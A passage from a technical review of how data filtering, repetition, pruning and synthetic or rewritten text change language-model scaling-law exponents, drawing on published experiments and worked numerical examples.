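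The published losses allow a rough check. Fitting each noise level separately gives a β of 0.38 for the clean text and 0.42 for the noisiest, which also has a floor 0.09 nats higher. Each fit has three unknowns and only three dataset sizes, so it always matches the losses exactly. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that cleaning this text would lower β slightly, if at all.

Judging by the same losses, the noisiest text did as well as about half as many clean tokens, at both 100 million and 1 billion tokens, as if the damaged documents taught the model nothing. In the formula Subramanyam's team use, the number of effective tokens depends on the exponent on their quality measure, 0.40, divided by β, and that ratio is almost exactly 1. The team describe their models as more robust than this because 0.40 is below 1, but that comparison leaves out the division by β.

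Training on 10 billion tokens of the noisiest text worked only as well as training on about a third as many clean tokens. A constant multiple therefore fits the first tenfold increase in data but not the second. This may be because such a small model runs out of capacity and has to use some of it on the noise. If so, the higher floor is specific to this model size and might be lower in a larger one.

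The other study, by Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, covers more than 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It estimates effective tokens from two properties of the text:

effective tokens = D · exp(c₁ · diversity + c₂ · syntheticity)

Diversity is high when a file-compression program can't shrink the text much. Syntheticity is high when a Llama 2 chat model predicts the text easily. The formula uses a single β of 0.37 for all the data. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the models' actual scores. That is a respectable fit, but it doesn't test whether β varies.

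There are other reasons not to treat this β as a property of text. The law predicts average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks instead of loss. The models also passed over their data between 9 and 48 times, so the effects of quality and repetition are hard to separate. The fitted c₁ is −12.8, so less diverse text counts as better. That may be true of the paraphrased documents in this experiment, but it is probably not a good rule for building datasets in general.

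Machine translation provides stronger evidence for a fixed exponent. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* measured scaling curves for datasets with different amounts of noise and found that moderate noise mainly shifted the curves without changing their slope. However, translation is a narrower task than predicting web text, and filters remove more than noise.

Filtering can also be used to flatten a scaling curve deliberately. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed material about a chosen domain and measured loss on that domain. Loss fell with a smaller compute exponent for the filtered models than for the ordinary ones. The fits didn't subtract a loss floor, so a higher floor might explain the smaller exponent, but either way the filtered models fell further behind as scale increased. Whether filtering improves or worsens the slope can therefore depend on whether the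 test covers the removed material.

### What repetition does to the curve

A model may see the same text more than once because the dataset contains many copies of a page, or because the developer trains on the whole dataset for several passes, called epochs. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez et al., 2022) observed that repeated text brings diminishing returns, so loss improves more slowly than the usual scaling law predicts.

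Muennighoff and colleagues put this into a formula in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla law with a number of effective tokens:

effective tokens = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The first few repeats are worth almost as much as new text, but returns diminish noticeably after about four epochs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that, under this formula, effective tokens can't exceed U(1 + R*), however long training continues.

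More recent measurements suggest that R* isn't a constant. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones at four to five epochs when training uses up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs when it uses 300. The number of epochs rises because, with more unique text per parameter, the damage from repetition shrinks faster than the benefit of new text.

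A strict filter can help a small training budget but hurt a large one, because the large budget has to repeat the filtered text more. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of web text, and a filter keeps the best 2%, or 200 billion tokens. Suppose also that each filtered token is worth two unfiltered ones the first time it is used, and that R* is 15.

| Training tokens | Epochs over the filtered text | Effective tokens, filtered | Effective tokens, unfiltered |
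|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 trillion | 1 | 0.4 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 5 | 1.8 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 5 trillion | 25 | 5.2 trillion | 5 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 50 | 6.2 trillion | 10 trillion |

The filter doubles the value of a short run, breaks even just above 5 trillion tokens and makes longer runs worse. From the top row to the bottom, training tokens grow 50-fold but the filtered text's effective tokens grow only 15-fold. An analyst who ignored repetition would therefore measure a β of about 0.20 for the filtered text instead of 0.285, even though the underlying exponent is the same.

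Goyal, Maini and colleagues argue in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that which dataset is better depends on how long the training run will be. Their evidence comes from models that connect images and text. Their law assumes that a dataset becomes less useful each time the model sees it again, and it predicts how strictly to filter for a given compute budget. With a lot of compute, less aggressive filtering is best.

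Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, extended the idea from exact copies to similar documents. They trained more than 400 models, with 20 million to 7 billion parameters, and devised a measure of density that is higher when documents cluster around the same topics. The Pile scored 0.64, a deduplicated version 0.56, and a version selected for low density 0.47. Models trained on denser text improved more slowly as training went on.

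Their law keeps α and β fixed but multiplies each term by a factor that grows with scale. This is weaker evidence for fixed exponents than it seems, because a growing factor can have the same effect as a lower exponent. If the factor on the data term doubles while the number of tokens grows a hundredfold, the term falls as though β were 0.15 lower. At 500 billion tokens, the new law's average prediction error was 0.16%, against 2.5% for the standard law, but at 5 billion tokens the new law had no advantage.

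Density explains only part of the slowdown. Chen and colleagues also trained small models on far more tokens than the optimal allocation. The slope of total loss against compute fell as the ratio of tokens to parameters rose to about 50, then stayed near 0.052 up to a ratio of 1,700. Their comparison of public models, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, is less useful because the difference in size could explain the result.

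### When no filter is the best filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how far the preference for looser filters goes. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, keeping between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of increasing size on each version for as many epochs as were useful, and measured loss on three collections of relatively clean text.

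The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six datasets at small budgets but the best at large ones. This depended on model size as well as training time. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to match four of the five filtered versions, but with 330 million or more, it beat all five after enough training.

Running out of text can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the role of model size. Mohri and colleagues investigated this by adding junk to the unfiltered sample. Random strings of letters did little lasting harm to large models. Documents with shuffled words hurt the smallest model but eventually helped one with 330 million parameters, presumably because they still show which words occur together. They suggest that a large network can process bad text in separate components, while in a small one it interferes with everything else.

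If that is right, filtering helps less as models grow, and the unfiltered text has the steeper curve. In QualityPajama's filtering sequence, β was also highest for the starting text, although none of the runs repeated the data. Mohri's team didn't fit α and β, so their experiment shows that the gain depends on scale but not which exponent changed.

The crossover moves to much larger compute budgets as the supply of text grows. For a model with one billion parameters, unfiltered text came out ahead after about one epoch with the 670-million-token sample, three with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text will beat RefinedWeb, a standard filtering recipe, at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite. Two methods of extrapolation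 gave similar answers, but both extend to 24,000 times the sample size. The same experiments favor filtering at any budget used so far.

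## Can pruned or synthetic data beat the usual power law?

In theory, pruning can make error fall exponentially with the number of examples kept for training, faster than any power law, if the developer can rank examples accurately and has far more than needed. Experiments with images show part of this effect. Replacing real text with text written by a language model tends to flatten the error curve instead, because the generator leaves out rare material. Mixing real and generated text has worked better, but part of that gain comes from the data and compute used to train the generator.

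### Why random examples lose their value

Pruning means choosing which examples to discard before training starts. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzes it in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A "teacher" splits an N-dimensional space with a flat boundary and labels each point by the side it lies on. The "student", a one-layer network with N parameters called a perceptron, tries to learn the boundary from labeled random points. Its error is the share of new points it labels wrongly.

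Each labeled point rules out some of the boundaries the student might have chosen. Once the student is nearly right, it labels most new points correctly, so most of them rule out little. The informative points lie in the wedge between the student's boundary and the teacher's. The chance that a random point lands there equals the error, so informative points become rarer as the student improves. After D random points, the next one supplies about N/D nats of information, and the error is proportional to N/D, a power law with an exponent of 1.

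Pruning can keep the information per point from falling toward zero. In Sorscher and colleagues' calculation, it levels off at one nat if the student trains only on well-chosen points. The share of all possible boundaries with an error below ε is roughly proportional to ε^N, so N points that each provide one nat shrink ε by a factor of e. Cutting the error tenfold then takes about 2.3N extra points, whether it starts at 10% or 0.1%. With random points, the same cut requires a dataset ten times as large.

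### Which examples to keep, and how many

The ranking uses each point's margin, which is its distance from the boundary. Points closer to the boundary are harder. In practice nobody knows the true boundary, so researchers briefly train a "probe" student and measure distances from its boundary instead. They then keep a fraction f of the points and train a new student on those from scratch.

When data are plentiful, keeping the hard points works best. The student can already find the approximate direction of the boundary, and only points near the boundary can correct the small errors that remain. When data are scarce, easy points work better. A point far out on one side shows roughly which way the boundary faces, while the label of a point almost on the boundary fits nearly any direction. A student with only a few hard examples therefore fits their accidental details. Sorscher and colleagues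 found the same switch when they trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

Keeping a fixed fraction of the data beats the power law only temporarily. The hardest 20% of points, for example, fill a band of fixed width around the boundary. The error falls exponentially at first, but once the student's remaining error is much smaller than the band, most points in the band are redundant too, and the error again falls as 1/D. Pruning then lowers the coefficient but doesn't change the exponent. To sustain the exponential decline, the developer has to narrow the band as the error shrinks, which means keeping a smaller fraction of a larger pool.

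If the band has to be about as narrow as the remaining error, cutting the error tenfold means keeping about a tenth of the previous fraction of the pool. The training set still grows a little, so the pool has to grow more than tenfold. In this model, pruning therefore saves training compute, but the error falls no faster with the number of points collected than it would with random points.

The ranking also has to be very accurate. If the probe's boundary is tilted by 10° from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20° the limit is 46%. If a student trained on the best 24% does as well as one trained on the whole pool, each point kept is worth about four random ones, and this factor stays the same as the pool grows. With an imperfect ranking, the error eventually stops falling exponentially and follows the old power law with a lower coefficient.

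### What pruning did for image recognition

Sorscher and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (a much larger set of labeled photographs). On all three, keeping the hardest images helped when the initial dataset was large and hurt when it was small, and the lowest error at each pruned size fell faster than a power law. On SVHN, they trained 300 more models close to this best-case curve, and an exponential fitted it much better than a power law. Error fell faster than a power law when the probe used to rank the images was trained for 40 passes over the data, but not when it was trained for only 4, as the theory predicts for a poor ranking.

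The main SVHN plots subtract an error floor of 1.1%, which weakens the evidence because subtracting too high a floor also makes a curve look steeper. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet plots don't subtract a floor. But all of these curves cover a limited range, and a curve can bend downward for a while without being exponential.

On the full ImageNet dataset, the gains were modest. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses. With all the images, accuracy was 90.8%.

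| How the researchers chose the images | 80% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Memorization score | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Uncertainty of an ensemble of networks | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| Distance from clusters of similar images | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Largest influence on a test image | 89.8% | 88.1% |

Retraining the same model from a different random start can change its accuracy by about half a point, so many of these differences could be noise. Interpolating between the random results suggests that the best 60% of images did about as well as a random 73%, and the best 80% about as well as a random 96%. In both cases, it took about 1.2 times as many random images to match the selected ones. ImageNet may be a hard test because its creators had already removed many uninformative images, but the ratio was about the same at both points, which shows no sign of a steeper curve.

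Ranking the images also takes compute. The memorization score measures how much an image's presence in the training set raises the model's chance of labeling it correctly, and computing it requires training many models with and without each image. Most of the less compute-intensive scores that had worked on small datasets did poorly on ImageNet. Sorscher and colleagues devised a score that needs no labels. A pretrained network groups similar images into clusters, and images far from the center of their cluster count as hard. This score roughly matched the memorization score until they discarded more than 20% to 30% of the images. Pruning with any of the scores also made rare categories rarer, which the researchers had to correct. They suggest training many models on the same pruned dataset to spread out the compute spent on a good ranking.

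It is also unclear how much training compute pruning saves. In the ImageNet scaling runs, every model trained for the same number of steps, so pruning reduced the number of images but not the compute. In a preliminary test that instead fixed the number of passes through the data, models trained on smaller datasets seemed to converge after about as many passes as those trained on larger ones, which would save compute in proportion to the images removed. Savings were larger for pretrained models. A network pretrained on a large version of ImageNet did as well after fine-tuning on 10% of CIFAR-10 as after fine-tuning on all of it.

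### When the hardest examples are mislabeled

Every label in the perceptron model is correct, so a hard example is one near the boundary, but in real data it may also be mislabeled. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, examined any method that scores each example and keeps those beyond a threshold. As the pool grows, such a method keeps every example in one region of the data and none from the rest. The student then trains on a different distribution from the one it is tested on, and collecting more data doesn't correct the difference.

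Their main theorem concerns binary classification with partly random labels. If the pruning score depends on the labels and the model is flexible enough, a model trained on less than some fraction of the data never reaches the best possible error, however large the original pool. Pruning this heavily by score therefore adds an error floor to the scaling law. Random pruning does reach the best possible error, because a random sample keeps the original distribution.

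An experiment with a simple statistical classifier shows how this happens. One corner of the data contained mostly zeros and the opposite corner mostly ones. Examples scored as harder when the best possible classifier gave their labels a lower probability. When the researchers kept only the hardest 20%, the corner that had been mostly zeros became mostly ones, because most of the examples left there were the rare exceptions. A student model trained on these examples learned the pattern backward.

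Ayed and Hayou propose a partial fix. They fill 10% of the kept set with random picks from the discarded examples and give these picks more weight in training. If the developer keeps 20% of the data, each random pick counts 41 times as much as an example kept for its score. The weighted sample then represents the original distribution, and the extra error disappears as the pool grows. But the fix doesn't reliably beat random pruning, and Ayed and Hayou don't claim that it beats the power law. They also cite evidence that most score-based methods do worse than random selection when 30% or less of the data remains, and the exponential decline requires pruning this strict.

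The main theorem doesn't apply to scores that ignore labels, such as Sorscher's cluster distances. Pruning with these scores can still fail, because the student gets no examples from the discarded region and its predictions there may be arbitrary. The two theories' conclusions differ mostly because of their assumptions about noise. The hardest examples are the most valuable when the labels are clean and the ranking is good, but they may be the worst when the labels are noisy.

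### Why language models are a harder case

Text resembles the noisy case, because even an ideal predictor cannot predict every next word with certainty. A passage with a high loss may contain an unfamiliar fact or just a list of serial numbers, and a score based on difficulty alone cannot distinguish them.

The limited supply of text is another obstacle. Beating the power law requires keeping a smaller fraction of the data as training runs grow, but a developer with a fixed pool has to keep a larger one. With a pool of 100 trillion tokens, a run of 1 trillion tokens can use the best 1%, but a run of 10 trillion has to use the best 10%. The average quality of the selected text therefore falls as runs grow, which makes the scaling curve flatter than it would be if the fraction stayed fixed.

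Most of the large claims for selecting language-model data come from companies that sell the service. Ari Morcos, a coauthor of the Sorscher study, now heads one of them, DatologyAI. In a conference talk, *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, Morcos (2026) reported that curated data improved a model that handles images and text by about 14 percentage points with everything else unchanged. He also compared this model with Qwen3.5-4B, which was about one point better but used 145 times as much training compute. The two models came from different developers, so data may not explain the whole difference.

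These results don't show what pruning does to an exponent, because DatologyAI's process combines filtering, balancing of topics, rewriting and a planned order of training, and the controlled comparison gives only a gain in accuracy. Morcos also reported that a straight line through the results of two models, each trained on 1 trillion curated tokens, nearly predicted the result of Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model that used about 50 times as much compute. That suggests the benefits of curation persist at larger scale, but without a matching line for uncurated text, it can't show that they grow.

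### What happens when a generator drops rare items

Text generators tend to leave out examples that a model needs, whereas pruning removes ones it can do without. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects Hutter's memorizing learner, which answers correctly only if it has seen an item before. The kth most common item has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), as in the frequency theory of skills.

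As that theory implies, D real examples cover items up to a rank of about D^(1/(1+a)), and the learner's error is proportional to D^(−a/(1+a)). Now suppose the examples come from a generator that produces only the M most common items. The learner never sees the others, whose combined frequency in real data is proportional to M^(−a). Leaving out constant factors, its error on real data is

error ≈ D^(−a/(1+a)) + M^(−a)

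The first term is the original power law with its exponent unchanged. The second is a floor that adding generated data cannot lower, and the curve flattens when D reaches about M^(1+a).

Generators lose rare items partly because developers often restrict them to the most likely next tokens to make the text more coherent. Even an unrestricted generator can't produce items missing from its training data. If it learned from D₀ real examples, M is about D₀^(1/(1+a)), which makes the floor D₀^(−a/(1+a)). A learner trained directly on those D₀ examples would have the same error, so a student that learns only from the generator can't do better than one trained on the generator's data.

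With a = 0.5 and a generator trained on a million examples, the formulas give these errors:

| Training examples | All real | All generated | 2% real, 98% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 10⁶ | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10⁸ | 0.22% | 1.2% | 0.79% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.05% | 1.0% | 0.17% |

Fitting the "all generated" column without a floor gives an exponent of 0.22 over the first hundredfold increase and 0.11 over the second, although the underlying exponent is 0.33 throughout.

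Mixing in real examples makes the error fall again. In the last column, the plateau ends at about 50 million examples, when the mixture contains a million real ones, as many as the generator learned from. The original exponent then returns, with a coefficient 3.7 times higher. By that stage, a developer could get almost the same error by training on the real examples alone. Generated examples are useful before then. A student with only 10,000 real examples can cut its error from 4.6% to about 2% by adding a million generated ones, because they contain some of what the generator learned from its larger dataset.

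A generator may also make rare items rarer without dropping them, so that their frequencies fall as k^(−(1+a′)), with a′ larger than a. The exponent then drops to a/(1+a′), as in the frequency theory. (The paper's wording reverses this comparison, but the formula is clear.) Lowering the generator's "temperature", which makes likely outputs even more likely, has this effect. With a = 0.5, a temperature of 0.9 would lower the exponent from 0.33 to 0.30.

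Damage accumulates if each generator learns from the output of the previous one. After n generations trained on datasets of the same size, the floor is about n times as high. This is known as model collapse.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 2.2 million short passages from Wikipedia. The model then rewrote the last quarter of each passage, and they trained the next model on those endings. The first generated dataset was less useful for training than the original, and the second was much worse. Replacing a random 2% of the generated text with original text greatly reduced the damage. In a separate test, transformers trained on generated answers to greatest common divisor problems failed to learn some of the rarer divisors. Adding real data let them resume learning after a plateau.

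The recovery is probably less complete for language than for arithmetic, where each question has one right answer. A language model learns probabilities, and if it trains on a mixture of real and distorted text, it learns the probabilities of the mixture. The difference between these and the real ones leaves an error that more of the same data won't remove. For images, Dohmatob and colleagues cite a study by Fan and colleagues, who observed worse scaling when models trained on pictures from text-to-image generators.

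### What happens when rewritten and natural text are mixed

A developer can also ask a model to rewrite existing documents, so that the facts come from real text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested this with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. They used the same three styles of synthetic text as QualityPajama, also generated by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model wrote the textbooks from outlines based on web pages.

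Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone at the larger data budgets. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind. In a finer search over mixing ratios, the best share of rewritten text was about 30%.

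The benefit of the mixtures depends on scale, but Kang and colleagues compare only the fitted loss floors and do not report whether the exponent changed. Ordinary web text had the highest floor, and a mixture with one-third encyclopedia-style articles had the lowest. A lower floor is enough to make the gain grow with scale. Under the 2022 Chinchilla fit, with β and B unchanged, lowering the floor by 0.05 nats for a one-billion-parameter model has the same effect as using 1.4 times the data at 10 billion tokens, 1.9 times at 100 billion and 3.9 times at a trillion.

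The floors are uncertain, however. In later QualityPajama fits by Ardalani and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Kang's, natural text had a lower floor than the mixture with two-thirds questions and answers, while Kang's team found the reverse. The two analyses may have used different test text, but if the ranking can reverse so easily, neither is good evidence about unlimited data. The measured gains up to 200 billion tokens are more reliable. Kang's team predicted the losses at that budget from smaller runs with an average error of 0.41%, or about 0.01 nats at a loss of 2.5.

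At a fixed model size, the mixtures improved relative to web text as the number of tokens grew. But when the models grew and the number of tokens stayed at 50 billion, the textbook mixture's advantage seemed to shrink, and models trained only on rewritten text fell behind those trained on web text. When data and model size grow together, the compute exponent may therefore change less than the data curves suggest.

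Kang and colleagues also checked whether the generator had lost rare words. The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary, and models had high losses on test words that were rare in training. This fits Dohmatob's theory and helps explain why mixtures beat purely synthetic text. But web text had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to the test, and models trained on it still did worse than those trained on the mixtures. Clearer presentation seems to compensate for some loss of variety, as long as enough natural text remains.

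### Can invented exercises keep improving a model?

Rewriting produces a limited number of versions of each page. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, tried to get more from the same documents by extracting mathematical concepts and combining them into new questions. Starting from 520,000 documents, they generated 7.4 million questions with answers, about 4.5 billion tokens, and fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They measured the error rate on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and fitted

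error = E + B/(D₀ + D^β)

D₀ represents what the model had learned before fine-tuning. The exponent β was 0.34 for the smallest model and the same higher value for the other two. The fits correctly predicted 60.0% accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model and 71.3% for the largest on the full dataset.

Qin and colleagues project that gains start to fade at about 300 billion tokens, which is 67 times more data than they used. Their extrapolation also implies that the 3-billion-parameter model would overtake the larger one, scoring 83.1% against 82.6% at a trillion tokens. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the fitted error floors are unreliable. In the study, error on one kind of task kept falling predictably up to 4.5 billion tokens. But there is no scaling curve for human-written exercises, so we can't tell whether the synthetic ones have a better exponent.

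A smaller experiment shows that the generation method affects when accuracy stops improving. The team used several methods to generate up to 300,000 questions from 2,000 documents. Accuracy leveled off when they only rephrased existing questions or asked the generator to imagine different authors, but it was still rising when they recombined concepts. In Dohmatob's terms, recombination may raise M, the number of different items the generator can produce, and so lower the error floor.

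### Counting the generator's data and compute

A model trained on generated text can learn things that were not in the source documents. In Qin's experiment, the source documents supplied topics, but a mathematics model with 72 billion parameters wrote the answers, using problem-solving ability from its own training. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger one. A steeper scaling curve for the smaller model may therefore reflect the much larger dataset that the stronger model had already learned from.

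Rewriting depends less on the generator's knowledge. Morcos argues that the document supplies the facts and the generator only changes their form, so a student can become more capable than the model that did the rewriting. Kang's team found some support for this by comparing Llama 3 generators of three sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better text than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model did no better, and its encyclopedia-style articles were worse. The test used a small student and only 5 billion training tokens, so a larger student might benefit from a stronger generator.

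A fair comparison has to include the compute used to generate the text. A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 billion operations to write a token, while training a student with one billion parameters uses about 6 billion operations per token. If the larger model rewrites a third of a 100-billion-token dataset, generating that text adds 78% to the compute needed to train the student. A fivefold saving in training compute then shrinks to 2.8-fold, and a tenfold saving to 5.6-fold, before counting the compute used to read the source pages. In Qin's study, writing the answers took about as much compute as training the largest student on them for three passes, and about eight times as much as training the smallest.

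Training a 7-billion-parameter generator on 2 trillion tokens would take 140 times the compute of the student's 100-billion-token run. Whether to count this compute depends on the question. A developer who already has the generator can reuse it, and can train many students on the same text. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a capability from scratch should include at least a share of the compute used to train the generator.

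Generation adds proportionally less compute for larger students. For a student with 70 billion parameters, generating the same rewritten text would add only about 1% to the training compute. But text from a 7-billion-parameter generator would probably help such a student much less. Kang's finding that synthetic text helped larger models less is consistent with this, though other explanations are possible. If the generator's advantage does fade as students get larger, experiments with small students will overstate how much the same text can help a student stronger than the generator.

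## What happens when data and architecture are varied together?

Data and architecture have mostly been studied in separate experiments, with different tests, tuning and ranges of scale. A fairer comparison varies both under the same conditions. In machine translation, ordinary changes to the data or the architecture left the data exponent nearly unchanged, but machine-generated training text lowered it. In models that match images with captions, changing the dataset and changing the model design each altered the measured scaling curves, and which dataset was better depended on the test.

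### One exponent for most changes in translation

In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, researchers trained translation models on between 500,000 and 512 million pairs of sentences, most of them English and German. They varied the architecture, the source of the text, the filter and the noise. For a model of fixed size, they fitted

L(D) = a · (1/D + c)^p

Here D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, a is a coefficient, and c reflects the model's limited capacity. When data is scarce, the loss falls as D^(−p). Beyond about 1/c million pairs (18 million for the standard model), it levels off toward a·c^p. The exponent p can't be compared directly with β, because this formula has no separate term for the irreducible loss.

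| What varied | Versions compared | Shared exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Encoder-decoder transformer, decoder-only transformer, transformer with an LSTM decoder | 0.285 |
| Filtering of web text | No filter and two filters (Bicleaner and CDS) | 0.278 |
| Random noise | None, in the source sentences, in the target sentences | 0.296 |
| Ordinary translated pairs | One dataset | 0.271 |
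| Back-translated pairs | Text from four sizes of generator | About 0.20 |

An encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. According to the fitted constants, when data were scarce, the version with an LSTM decoder needed 8% more data than the standard transformer, and the decoder-only model needed 25% less. The decoder-only model also leveled off at a higher loss, so its curve crosses the standard model's at around 10 million sentence pairs, even though both have the same exponent.

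Differences in setup may explain why the LSTM curve in the translation experiment is much steeper than the one Gundlach's team measured. The translation model kept a transformer to read the source and worked on single sentences, so a decoder with limited memory would do little harm. The translation curves also show loss against data at a fixed model size, not against compute.

Filtering lowered the coefficient. One million pairs filtered with Bicleaner were worth about 1.8 million unfiltered pairs, while 100 million filtered pairs were worth about 130 million. The gain shrank because model size limited how low the loss could go, and all three models were approaching nearly the same limit. A filter can therefore become less useful as the dataset grows, even if it doesn't change the exponent.

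These results support the architecture half of the claim and count against the data half, but they can't rule out small changes in the exponent. The researchers fitted each group of curves with a single shared exponent and judged the fit to be good. They estimate that 2% random variation in the loss gives a fitted exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. Tuning dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, changed the exponent from 0.27 to 0.23. A filter that raised the exponent by 0.02 or 0.03 could have gone undetected.

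### Which noise made a difference?

The researchers also corrupted clean text by changing 10% of the characters, deleting 15% of the words and mismatching 10% of the sentence pairs. The model's loss leveled off at 0.87 with clean text, 1.00 with noisy source sentences and 1.98 with noisy target sentences. More data could not make up for these increases at this model size. The evidence for a shared exponent is weak for the noisy targets, though, because that loss curve begins to level off at about 3 million pairs and most of the runs used more.

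Back-translation was the only intervention that clearly changed the exponent. It pairs real German sentences with English versions produced by another model. If that model was trained on no text about animals, for example, it will keep making the same mistakes about animals, so extra examples don't average them out. While data are scarce, halving the loss takes about 13 times as many ordinary pairs but 32 times as many back-translated ones. The exponents differ by 0.07, roughly two and a half times what random variation would typically produce.

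A larger generator lowered the coefficient and the final loss but did not restore the exponent. This fits Dohmatob's theory that a generator can flatten the curve by distorting the distribution of its training data. The result shows that data can change an exponent, though here the change was for the worse. Wang notes that the study does not establish whether the exponent would stay stable under other interventions and on other tests.

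### Six datasets and one model design

Brandfonbrener and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models, although they kept the architecture fixed. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, which ranged from general web pages to pure program code, using between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. They then paired models that had the same size and number of training tokens but different training text. The two losses, each measured on the model's own kind of text, followed

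L₁ − E₁ = K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ

If κ is 1, the two datasets have the same exponents and K measures the difference in coefficients. Across all pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72, so if one dataset had a compute exponent of 0.155, another's would lie between about 0.136 and 0.175. The widest gap in exponents was between program code and a general mixture of text. Curves fitted to the small models also predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times the compute.

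Even a change of subject this large moved the exponents by only about 13%, so ordinary filtering is less likely to have a large effect. But the comparison doesn't isolate quality, because code is easier to predict than prose and each dataset had its own test. The estimates of κ also depend on the loss floors, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider fundamentally difficult to estimate.

Their formula multiplies α and β by the same κ, so the best model size for a given budget is the same for every dataset. A particle physics experiment suggests this doesn't hold everywhere. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. With no pretraining, the best number of training examples grew as C^0.48. After pretraining on a varied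 set of simulated jets that resembled the final task, it grew as C^0.78.

These are allocation exponents, so they don't show that the loss falls faster. If α and β both start at 0.3, the same shift could come from α rising to 1.04, which would raise the compute exponent from 0.15 to 0.23, or from β falling to 0.09, which would lower it to 0.07. Uslu and colleagues fitted a full scaling law that might have distinguished these cases, but it described their data poorly. Their largest model had only 10.5 million parameters.

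### Why loss-to-loss curves don't measure the compute exponent

*LLMs on the Line* tested the effects of both training data and architecture by comparing more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of models. These included transformers such as Llama, as well as Mamba, a different design that summarizes earlier text in a state of fixed size. The researchers plotted each model's loss on one text against its loss on another text or on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the training data shifted these curves substantially, but changing the architecture barely moved them.

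The table shows losses for models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a broader web collection. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and MMLU contains exam questions.

| Training text | Architecture | FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
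| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |

Training on educational text greatly reduced the loss on exam answers, but C4 was slightly better for everyday scenes. Switching between Llama and Mamba made little difference to either loss.

However, a loss-to-loss plot can't show whether architecture changes the compute exponent, because it plots two losses of the same model against each other and leaves out compute. Suppose one architecture's reducible training loss falls as C^(−0.15) and another's as C^(−0.10). To halve that loss, the first needs about 100 times the compute and the second about 1,000 times. If models with equal training losses also have equal test losses, both architectures trace the same curve, and the second moves along it more slowly as compute grows.

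The result is therefore about transfer. At a given training loss, a model's training data largely determines how well it does on other tests. A dataset can still change the compute exponent on a particular test, even if γ stays the same, by changing the power that relates reducible test loss to reducible training loss. *LLMs on the Line* recommends choosing data for performance on the tests that matter and architecture for efficient use of compute.

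### Image models and the choice of test

The dependence on the test is clearer in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of possible categories, or retrieve the image that best fits a caption. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on LAION, a public dataset, and compared them with OpenAI's models of the same architectures, which were trained on a private dataset called WIT-400M. The slopes below show how fast error fell as compute increased.

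| Test | LAION | WIT-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Harder variants of ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Retrieval on MS-COCO | 0.08 | 0.05 |
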